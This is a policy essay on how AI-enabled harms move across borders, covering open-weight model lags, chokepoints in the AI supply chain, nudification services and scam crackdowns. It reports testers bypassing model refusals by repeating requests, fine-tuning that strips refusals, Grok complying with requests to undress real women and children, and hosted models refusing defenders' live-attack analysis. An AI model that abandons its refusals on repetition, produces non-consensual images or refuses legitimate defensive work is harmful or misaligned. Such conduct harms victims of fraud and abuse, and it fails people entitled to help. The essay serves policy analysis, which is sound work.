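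Bitcoin mining never disappeared from China after the 2021 ban. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) reported that the country again had 14% of the world total, the third-largest share, as miners used cheap electricity and spare data-centre space in provinces such as Xinjiang.

Mining is an extreme case because miners have no local customers. The network pays them the same wherever they are, so China could cut off their electricity but not their access to the market. In the formula, their lost home-market profit is therefore zero, and they gain by moving whenever it costs less than closing down.

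Kazakhstan took in many of the departing miners, but after power cuts it raised their taxes and began pursuing unregistered sites. Its share of global mining fell within months. A haven may become less welcoming once the business it attracted causes problems at home.

China banned bitcoin mining partly to save energy, so electricity use is one measure of the harm. The ban may have relieved China's own power grid, but the Cambridge article cites research suggesting that it made bitcoin's worldwide environmental footprint worse.

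### Why exchanges moved and traders did not

Exchanges such as BitMEX and Binance clearly arranged their businesses to avoid American rules, which seems hard to reconcile with Feinstein and Werbach's results. Part of the explanation is that the study measured sudden changes in trading on exchanges located in the country that acted, so it would not have detected this avoidance. An exchange registered in the Seychelles from the start had nothing to move, and a gradual shift of Americans to a foreign exchange would not have produced a sharp drop after any one announcement.

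Exchanges also have far more to gain than traders from avoiding identity checks. A check might take a trader ten minutes, while opening a foreign account could take days, so most traders would comply. An exchange has to pay for the staff and software to check millions of people, and it loses the customers who refuse. Registering abroad costs it little as long as its customers can still reach it. Binance's efforts to keep its most valuable American customers fit this pattern.

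A ban gives traders a stronger reason to move, because obeying it means giving up trading. Dufouleur cites Borri and Shakhnov, who found that after China closed its exchanges in 2017, trading there fell substantially but rose on exchanges that used the Korean won, the yen and the dollar, and on Chinese peer-to-peer platforms. Overall, the evidence suggests that moderate rules change where companies register but leave most customers where they are, while bans also move some customers.

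### Threats, delays and moves by AI firms

Much of the evidence offered that AI rules will drive firms abroad comes from the firms themselves. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against relaxing safety rules to win a race, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. Industry testimony also predicts a "brain drain" to places like the United States and Dubai. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that China, the rival American firms fear most, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. This weakens the claim that a regulated country must lose to an unregulated one, but it does not show that firms would stay.

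A threat to leave is weak evidence that a firm will go, because threats are easy to make and a firm that wants lighter rules has the same reason to make one either way. The formula is a better guide to how seriously to take the threat. The European Union's AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they intend people in the EU to use their system's output. A developer that registers in Dubai still owes the same duties for its EU customers, so it saves money only if it gives up those customers or expects the EU not to enforce the law.

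*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes ways a firm might avoid the EU AI Act by moving only some of its work abroad. The firm could have a person abroad make the final decision on an AI system's advice, then argue that the decision reaching Europe is not the system's output. It could also process copyrighted works outside the EU, where the reach of European copyright law is unclear, to limit how far the Act applies while still affecting the European market.

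Delayed releases are better evidence than threats because a firm that delays a release gives up users. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, then restored it about a month later with new privacy information and controls. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. In both cases the companies stayed where they were and residents went without a product. OpenAI's quick return suggests that the Italian market was worth more than the changes cost. Meta's decision is harder to interpret, since a company can blame regulation for a delay that also suits it commercially.

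Actual moves are the strongest evidence that rules drive services abroad, but only when they respond to the kind of rule under discussion. Chinese developers, for example, have rented advanced chips in other countries because American export controls kept those chips out of China. This shows that computing can move when a firm needs it badly enough, but not that a developer would leave a large market to avoid a safety test.

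Firms have so far faced few binding safety rules that they could avoid by moving abroad. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn them into legal requirements. Firms that did not move under voluntary commitments may behave differently once compliance becomes expensive, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of stricter laws.

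The formula also leaves out a cost of moving. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that firms must weigh the gains from regulatory arbitrage against the cost of fragmentation, meaning the cost of complying with many different sets of rules. A developer that sells worldwide may prefer one demanding standard to a dozen conflicting ones, and Lancieri expects groups of like-minded countries to try to agree on common rules. The argument is based on theory and on examples from fields such as privacy and competition law, and it includes no estimate of how many firms would stay.

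The seller of the bank-impersonation agent would choose differently from a large developer. The seller makes $70,000 a year in profit and has no lawful version of the product to sell, so a move costing $10,000 a year would be worthwhile even if it cut that profit by five-sixths. A common standard would not help this seller, who does not intend to meet any standard.

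## Which parts of an AI service can move abroad

The seller of the bank-impersonation agent can register a company abroad cheaply, but an AI service also needs computers, a model, customers and a way to get paid. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicted that firms would spread these parts across countries to escape AI regulation, as offshore finance does with trusts, companies and bank accounts. In his example, a firm's home country forbids it to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country. The firm could use a holding company in Bermuda to license a model from an Irish firm, buy training data from a country with weak privacy law, lease a data centre in Brazil and send the profits to a shell company in Guernsey.

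Nussbaum also compared AI to shipping, where owners register ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules. He reasoned that AI firms should find it easier to avoid rules by going abroad, since ships are large and easy to track. But a Liberian-registered ship still has to unload in its customers' ports, where officials can inspect it, and some parts of an AI service also have to stay close to its customers or victims.

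His article was a forecast and contained no measurements. In 2023 the most capable models belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and he expected smaller and less careful organisations to get such models later. Open-weight models have since made that possible.

### The links in the chain

The table takes its chip figures and its list of large cloud firms from *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), which traces AI from chip makers to end users. The last column gives rough estimates for a small offender such as the seller in country B.

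| Link | Main suppliers | Where they are | Replacing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs 80–95% of AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands | Years for a country, but the seller only rents |
| Data centre | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, plus many smaller hosts | The big three are American, the rest worldwide | Probably days |
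| Open model weights | A handful of strong developers | Mostly China, also the United States and France | An hour or two to download |
| Hosted access to the strongest models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | United States | About a day, for a model some months behind |
| Agent software | Countless programmers | Anywhere | Minutes, from a saved copy |
| Customer account | Every host and model provider | Wherever the provider is | Minutes, or longer if the provider checks identity |
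| Card payments | A few card networks and the banks that accept risky merchants | The largest networks are American, the banks worldwide | Weeks, plus any money the bank holds back |
| App stores | Apple and Google | United States | A website, if customers will use one |
| The victim's bank, phone company and devices | Many firms | The victim's country | Impossible without choosing another victim |

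Chips are the most concentrated link in the AI supply chain, but Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting advanced chips constrains medical research as much as weapons development. Cloud firms can act more precisely because they already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut off a customer at once. However, customers can move to a host in another country, and governments that dislike American oversight may pay for their own data centres.

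A single request to a model can involve four countries even when nobody is trying to hide. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a user in one country, a provider headquartered in a second, chips from a company in a third and a data centre in a fourth. Some networks also split one request among computers in several countries, so no single host handles all of it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

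A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can refuse a request, record it, limit how many a customer sends or close the account. According to Ansari, in May 2026 OpenAI kept abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and Google kept them for 90, though some customers could opt out of OpenAI's logging. These controls are less effective when the provider is wrong about who is using an account, as Microsoft was when Storm-2139 used stolen credentials.

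The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers over copies that other people run. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove the refusals with a little more training, called fine-tuning.

Sometimes even that is unnecessary. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but they got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

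Refusals by hosted models can also obstruct defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, so Hugging Face, which distributes AI models online, used its own copy of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

Any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so many people use these models through a host. A host can refuse and record requests, as OpenAI can, but one in a haven may choose not to. The developer's licence offers little protection against such a host. Amazon's licence for its open-weight model Ergo includes an acceptable use policy and requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access and has revenue above $20 million a year, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A small offshore host falls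 below the revenue limit and could ignore the policy.

### How far behind the open models are

In December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Using it through Moonshot cost half as much as using Opus 5.5.

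Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for the first months of 2026.

The lag is longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. AISI had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model performed comparably to one Anthropic had released in June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held. The comparison used three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest.

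These lags show how long defenders have before a given ability becomes available without safeguards, but not when offenders will use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates three quantities: the gap between releases, the time an offender takes to switch models, and the date of an actual attack. A fraudster who finds last year's model good enough doesn't have to wait.

Amazon released Ergo, an open model, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of coding tasks taken from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of training, compared with 59% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model, and 85% for Opus 5.5. Kimi did better than Ergo on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon listed, and both beat Opus 5.5 on one of them, DeepSWE. Ergo trailed by much more on Amazon's longest tasks, passing 21% compared with 73% for Claude Fable 5.2. That gap matters for an agent that has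 to work alone for many hours, but probably much less for one that follows a telephone script.

Tasks cost an average of $1.41 each with Ergo, a tenth of what they cost with Opus 5.5. If the user also pays for failed attempts, each passed task costs about $2.16 with Ergo, about an eighth of the roughly $16.50 it costs with Opus 5.5.

### Running a strong model privately

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its smallest version takes up 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. The model uses only about 5% of its parameters for any one piece of text, which reduces the computation needed, but the operator normally has to keep all of them in the chips' memory. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 GB of memory, so five could just hold Ergo, and a standard server with eight would leave memory free for the model's computations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model in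 the three-trillion-parameter class. Stored as compactly as Ergo, it would take up about 1.7 TB and need two such servers.

Suppose an eight-chip server rents for $30 an hour. Running it all year would cost about $263,000, well over the $100,000 the seller in country B takes in. The $30,000 the seller spends on running costs would pay for 1,000 hours, less than three a day. At Amazon's price of $3 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), $30 would buy 10 million tokens, and the seller would pay nothing while the agent was idle. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) likewise reports that hosting Ergo privately costs more, and that businesses accept this to protect their data. An offender would instead be paying for a model whose provider cannot cut off access.

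Self-hosting also takes skill. Common free software can run Ergo, but Amazon tuned the model for its own chips. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), it was unclear how easily customers could run it elsewhere at first.

The seller may not need a model this large. Ansari notes that small models on consumer hardware can now do tasks that once required a cloud data centre, and a phone scam probably requires a less capable model than software engineering does.

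Building a new model costs far more than running one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that training a leading model cost about $1.5 billion in 2026, but that a developer starting from an open model could reach the previous generation's ability for roughly a fortieth of that. A haven that wanted an AI industry could therefore avoid most of the training cost if it accepted models a generation behind.

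### Controls at the moment of use

Governments have mostly attached AI rules to the training of large models. Ansari examined 20 controls that apply when someone uses a model, such as identifying customers, filtering outputs, limiting requests and confining an agent to an isolated computer. Fifteen use technology that large providers already sell, though often in a form too weak for a regulator to rely on. A second person checked the readiness ratings for seven of the controls and agreed exactly on five.

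Ansari then rated the 20 controls against different adversaries. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, and three were adequate against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself, and 17 were inadequate, mainly because such an organisation can use its own computers and avoid the provider's logs and filters.

Anyone who can rent an eight-chip server, not just a state, can run Ergo beyond the reach of Amazon's filters. Ansari's ratings cover models on commercial platforms, and Ansari treats private use of open-weight models as a limit on that coverage. The 13 adequate controls therefore apply only to people who stay with a provider that uses them.

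Fine-tuning can remove refusals that the developer trained into a model, but not a host's separate filter, its limit on requests or its power to close an account. A host that wants to can still use these controls on an open-weight model. Ansari adds that much of the world has no large data centres to regulate and can only influence how people use AI. Country A in the invented case is in this position.

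### Which links are hard to replace

The spam studies judged a chokepoint by what it costs a wrongdoer to replace a supplier, including the profit lost while waiting. The seller in country B makes $70,000 a year in profit, so losing a hosted model and taking a day to switch to an open one would cost about $190. Losing a merchant account for three weeks would cost about $4,000, plus up to $5,000 if the bank had held back 10% of sales for six months. Eight closures a year at the full $9,000 each would make the business unprofitable.

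Card payments therefore meet the test, but only while customers insist on paying by card. People who subscribe to a fraud tool may accept cryptocurrency more readily than people who buy pills. App stores meet the test for services that ordinary people want on their phones, because Apple and Google control most of that market and a developer who moves abroad still needs them. The bank-impersonation agent doesn't need an app, so country A can't use app stores to put pressure on its seller.

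Offenders can easily replace hosting, agent software and ordinary customer accounts with foreign ones, as spammers did with web addresses and servers. Published weights can't be kept in one country at all, because anyone can download them and run them elsewhere. Limits on chips can hold back a country or company that wants to train leading models, which is why American export rules focus on them, but they don't stop an offender who rents a few chips by the hour.

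The victim's bank and phone company are the hardest links for the offender to avoid. Although there are many banks and phone companies, unlike the few providers at a typical chokepoint, country A can bind them all with one law. The seller can respond only by targeting people in a country with weaker rules or reaching victims through services the law does not cover.

Hosted access to the strongest models is a temporary chokepoint for harms that require abilities open models lack, such as the hardest network attacks. According to 2026 measurements, it lasts three to seven months for each new level of ability.

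## Nudification services, 2023 to 2026

A nudification service uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic image of that person naked. Governments have tried both conduct rules and enabling-service rules against these services, so nudification is the first AI harm with a record of both approaches. Withholding the strongest models does not stop these services, because models that anyone can download are good enough. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request.

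### The business and its suppliers

Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that signing up for a nudification site takes only an email address and that the first few pictures are free. Almost any portrait on the internet can be used as the source. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* examined 20 popular sites and found that most explicitly advertised undressing women. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate that the trade is worth over $36 million.

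Many operators are abroad and hard to identify. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced Clothoff, one of the best-known services, and several similar sites to three companies. The companies at first seemed to run separate brands, but older copies of some Clothoff pages named the company behind two rival brands as their owner, and the payment pages looked nearly identical. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) likewise found that small groups of connected operators often run many sites. An authority that closes one site may therefore leave its owner with several others.

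Nudification sites rely on well-known companies. In 2025 the publication Indicator inspected the source code of 85 sites for its article *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Some sites took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through a middleman.

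These counts show which companies serve the sites, but not how hard those companies would be to replace. A site that loses Google sign-in can ask for an email address instead, and McColo's customers found other hosts within months. Payment services are probably harder to replace, but operators have found a way around card checks. ISD reports that some sites and most Telegram bots accept Telegram Stars, credits that users buy through Apple's or Google's app store. The buyer's bank presumably sees only a purchase from Apple or Google. Apple and Google could refuse to sell Stars, but that would also affect lawful users.

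A supplier's withdrawal helped close one large site. MrDeepFakes, which published deepfake pornography and had over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after what its operators called a "critical service provider" permanently ended its service. They also blamed data loss, so the site might have survived with a backup. They never named the provider, which makes it hard for a regulator to repeat what happened.

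### Prosecutions under the Take It Down Act

By 2025 every American state had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but many of these laws did not cover images made with AI, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish such images, whether real or made with AI. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person is identifiable and did not consent, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. This offence does not cover someone who makes a fake image and keeps it.

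James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and later received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of child abuse, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing a fake nude alone. The U.S. Department of Justice said he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. The arrest stopped him, but cutting off his access to any one of these tools would hardly have slowed him down.

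Prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men in May 2026, alleging in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that they had posted thousands of images of celebrities, politicians and people they knew.

Acting against an offender abroad requires more cooperation. In June 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police reported the site to the Americans, who gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. Because the authorities targeted a person and the money as well as the web addresses, the site should be harder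 to rebuild than a spam operation that lost only its servers. However, all the countries involved were willing to help, which a haven would not have been.

Search engines can also keep listing pages from sites that have closed. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. For 26 members, a search engine still listed pages on web addresses that had gone offline, for example after a seizure. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically drop a site's pages once the authorities seize its address.

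### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act also regulates enabling services. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to give people a way to report an intimate image, and to remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this duty and has written to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and other large platforms to remind them of it (FTC, 2026).

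The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. The duty to remove images on request suits these companies less well than social networks, because if a tool gives an image only to the user who ordered it, the victim may not know that it exists and cannot ask anyone to remove it. The campaign group NCOSE supports the Act, but its timeline in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* lists the 12 letters and does not record any site closing because of them. In September the FTC was explaining to victims how to report a platform that had missed the deadline. No one has measured how often platforms miss it.

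Shultz and colleagues criticise Europe's existing rules on similar grounds. Those rules depend on victims finding and reporting the images, and their strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. A 48-hour limit also gives platforms a reason to delete before they investigate, as defenders of immunity would predict.

### Suing the operators

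San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of nudification sites in August 2024. GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes* called it the first suit against the makers of the tools and noted that the companies it targeted were in Britain and Estonia. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that Chiu faced "an uphill battle". She thought that if the defendants ignored the case, the city could win by default and might still get some sites taken offline through orders affecting the companies that register web addresses.

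About ten months later, one defendant, Briver, agreed to a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). By then ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* later reported two settlements and 11 sites shut down in California.

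Getting half of the 22 sites to close or block Californians is a good result for one city. But the city's totals do not separate the two groups, and a site that only blocks Californians can keep its customers everywhere else, as the casinos that left Michigan did. Chiu's office also had to add new websites and owners to its complaint, and Chiu said that others needed to take responsibility for "stamping it out". Nobody has measured how many Californians moved to the sites that stayed open.

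### Advertising and app stores

In 2025, Meta sued one supplier of these tools for advertising them on its platforms. It also blocked searches for terms such as "nudify", as AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes, but the advertisements continued. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 of them on Facebook and Instagram from 10 September 2025, for 11 tools, and more than 25,000 over the year. Suing one company at a time is slow because an advertiser who loses an account can open another. Meta could check advertisers before it accepts their money, as phone carriers must check the companies that send them calls.

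Reports conflict on whether Apple's and Google's app stores carry nudification apps. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, found no apps in either store that were specifically designed to make nude images, and concluded that the stores had banned them successfully. Indicator reported at about the same time that nudification tools often had apps in both. Euronews' *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026) put worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million. One likely explanation for the conflicting reports is that some developers present their apps as ordinary photo editors, which a search for dedicated nudification apps would miss.

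Pressure on the app stores may also have sent users to websites. Offlimits found that Google's first search results led to pages that compared and promoted nudification sites. Google had promised in 2024 to remove or demote such links, but The Fuller Project reported that the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar had found it lagging.

### Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to show real women and children in bikinis or otherwise undressed, and it often complied. Euronews put the number of non-consensual images in the millions. Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer, xAI, joined in by having Grok show him in a bikini and later said that people who misused it would "suffer consequences", according to the technology policy blog Techdirt. In Peter Swire's terms, the operator was an "elephant" because it had offices, assets and a famous owner.

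Conduct rules worked better against Grok users than they do against users of anonymous sites. Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse images, in some cases because X had reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. If the same people had run an open-weight model at home, there would have been no provider to report them.

People depicted in the images sued xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor, wrote in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that regulators could also use European law to order X to change the feature or switch it off, and fine it heavily if it refused.

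A large company can also fight a rule in court, as xAI did in July 2026 when it sued to block Minnesota's law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, detests the technology but thought the company had a good case. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and the law applies even when the person pictured has consented. In September a judge ruled against xAI, reasoning that it could not show the urgent harm it alleged because it had waited almost three months to sue. Masnick complained in Techdirt that the judge had missed the free-speech problem.

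Outsiders cannot easily check how much the problem on X has shrunk. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, used EU law to request public data on these tools from the large platforms. Apple and Google provided it, but X refused. The European Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly for withholding data from researchers.

### Banning the tools in Europe

Before the EU had a specific ban, individual countries used older laws. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered Clothoff to stop processing Italians' personal data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). Italy was then still trying to collect the fine it had imposed on Clearview AI under the same body of law.

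The EU ban, an amendment to the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate clause covers child abuse material. The operator of a site is therefore a principal offender even if a customer chooses every photo. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One maximum fine would roughly equal the estimated value of the whole trade, but regulators can collect it only from a company they can find.

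The consent condition avoids one of Masnick's objections to the Minnesota law, but it makes violations harder to prove. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that the main safeguard on the leading sites was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm they had consent. Indicator tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

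The test suggests that the sites had no effective filter, although undressing an imaginary person does not itself break the ban. An investigator can legally buy pills to trace a pharmacy's bank, but cannot upload a stranger's photo to test a nudification site. Mantzarlis therefore proposes giving regulators either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal way to run tests with photos donated by volunteers.

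Nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That fits the expectation that companies inside the EU will obey first, though one site is weak evidence. The ten sites had about 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. They would therefore lose about a sixth of their visits by leaving the EU, a much larger loss than a casino takes by leaving Michigan, so they have more reason to stay and risk a fine.

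The trade did not appear to be shrinking before the ban. A year earlier, ten leading sites that Indicator tracked had just over 10 million visits in a month, up 4% in six months. The apparent fourfold rise since then could partly reflect differences in which sites were on the two lists.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and some countries were not ready. Austria had not named an authority on the first day, according to the Austrian Greens (2026), and Ireland's office was five months old. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Commission moved faster against the large intermediaries. Using a separate law on online platforms, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the same day how they were preventing the tools from spreading.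 The announcement does not mention a request to payment firms, although card networks put the most effective pressure on sellers of counterfeit software.

Britain has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule, and its government planned to ban the tools by the end of 2026. Digital Watch reported that ministers proposed guidance requiring internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply and fall outside the Online Safety Act. If British providers block the sites and EU providers do not, the difference in traffic could provide the comparison that earlier blocking campaigns lacked.

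## Punishing harmful uses of AI across borders

Many critics of AI regulation oppose bans on tools, such as the EU's ban on nudification services, and would punish only customers who use AI to commit fraud or break into computers. Such conduct rules deter only people the police have some chance of reaching, and a 2026 American crackdown on scams is evidence of how far that reach extends.

### The case for regulating use

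The same output can be harmless or criminal depending on who uses it. A bank's marketing staff and a fraudster might both ask a model for a friendly message about a savings account, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Police who investigate a complaint can find out who sent the message and where the money went.

An article in Fortune (2026) applies this reasoning to pre-release tests. A complete test would have to cover every setting a system might operate in and every tool it might use, including tools not yet built. The article proposes evaluating AI systems continuously while people use them, and compares this with how states regulate driving and medicine. Duties can then grow with the risk of the activity. The EU's AI Act partly works this way, with heavy duties for systems that screen job applicants and hardly any for spam filters.

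Much of the law needed to punish harmful uses already exists. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, points out that a murderer is guilty whatever the weapon, and that lawmakers do not write separate rules for making hammers. The American wire fraud statute covers any scheme to defraud that uses electronic communications across state or national borders, so it would apply to a subscriber whose AI agent phoned the retired teacher. Markovic quoted David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, as saying of the scams in the 2026 crackdown that "the technology may be new, but the frauds are familiar".

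Duties on developers, by contrast, can affect everyone who uses a model. Suppose a model has 10 million customers, 1,000 of them fraudsters, and checking each customer costs $2. The checks cost $20 million in total, nearly all of it paid by honest customers. That is $20,000 per fraudster if the checks catch every one. If nine in ten of the fraudsters then switch to an open-weight model, which takes about a day, the cost rises to $200,000 for each one stopped.

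Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, worries more about products that liability would keep developers from releasing. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, she imagines a law that makes a carmaker liable if a suicide bomber uses one of its cars. Under that law, the carmaker could sell only to people whose use of the car it controlled. She argues that AI developers who must anticipate every later use face the same constraint, and so cannot safely publish a model for others to adapt.

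The car analogy fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because a carmaker loses control of a car after selling it, while the provider of a hosted model keeps control of the model. Carmakers also have to meet safety standards for brakes and lights before they can sell a car, even though drivers cause most crashes.

Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* argues that regulating uses of AI often leads to much broader regulation than regulating models. A rule for AI in hiring could bind every employer that uses it, while a rule for the developers of the largest models binds a handful of companies. This is a problem for new rules about particular uses, but not for fraud law, which already binds everyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that rules on either models or uses can deal with the most distinctive risks of developing the most advanced AI. It favors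 regulating the large developers as companies, much as states regulate banks and insurers.

### Local businesses and foreign developers

A country with no AI developers can still enforce rules on how businesses there use AI. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call such countries "deployer states" in *Global AI Governance*, a post on an Oxford law blog. They expect many small and medium-sized firms to adapt existing models, because this costs about as much as ordinary software development. The state can fine these firms without help from abroad because they are within its borders.

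Hacker and colleagues expect other advantages. A market of many small firms has less power to press for lenient enforcement or to outbid the regulator for technical staff. Firms that follow the rules have a reason to sue a rival that saves money by ignoring them.

Goldsmith made a similar case for local control in 1998. Local control should work for a clinic or lender with a local address, but not for the seller in country B.

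Hacker and colleagues accept that regulating local businesses cannot deal with every risk, and that foreign developers are much harder to reach. They think only a handful of states have enough power to enforce digital rules abroad. They recommend that the others form coalitions in the bodies that write international technical standards, where each country usually has one vote. This could influence developers who want to sell lawfully in many countries, but fraudsters have no reason to follow technical standards.

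### The American crackdown on scams

Executive Order 14390, which President Trump signed on 6 March 2026, alleges that foreign regimes often give scam groups willing or tacit support (White House, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*, 2026). It required officials to review the government's diplomatic, technical and regulatory tools and write an action plan naming the groups behind scam centres (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Combats Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes*, 2026).

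On 24 November the Justice Department (2026) announced that prosecutors had acted against over 800 defendants in more than 400 cases since the order. Todd Blanche, by then attorney general, had told prosecutors in an April 2025 memorandum to pursue criminals instead of the cryptocurrency platforms they used. The total combines new charges, extraditions, verdicts and sentences, so many of the cases probably began before March. It also covers scams whether or not they involved AI.

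Prokerala's *US scam crackdown targets more than 800 people* (2026) reports that the authorities had brought 30 people to the United States to face scam charges, under 4% of the defendants. Some of the others are presumably still abroad, but neither Prokerala nor Markovic says how many.

Many cases were at least partly domestic. In Georgia, prosecutors charged 14 people over a scheme in which prison gang members allegedly used smuggled phones to threaten strangers with arrest for missing jury duty. Some of the accused were already in prison at the time. Because punishment had not been enough, the FCC responded on 19 November by restricting the tool itself, letting prisons jam contraband phones.

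The FBI's Operation Blackout concentrated on scam compounds overseas. It helped break up more than 29 of them in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and led to federal charges against more than 50 people. Foreign authorities arrested or detained more than 320 others with the FBI's help, and whether those people face trial depends on the countries holding them.

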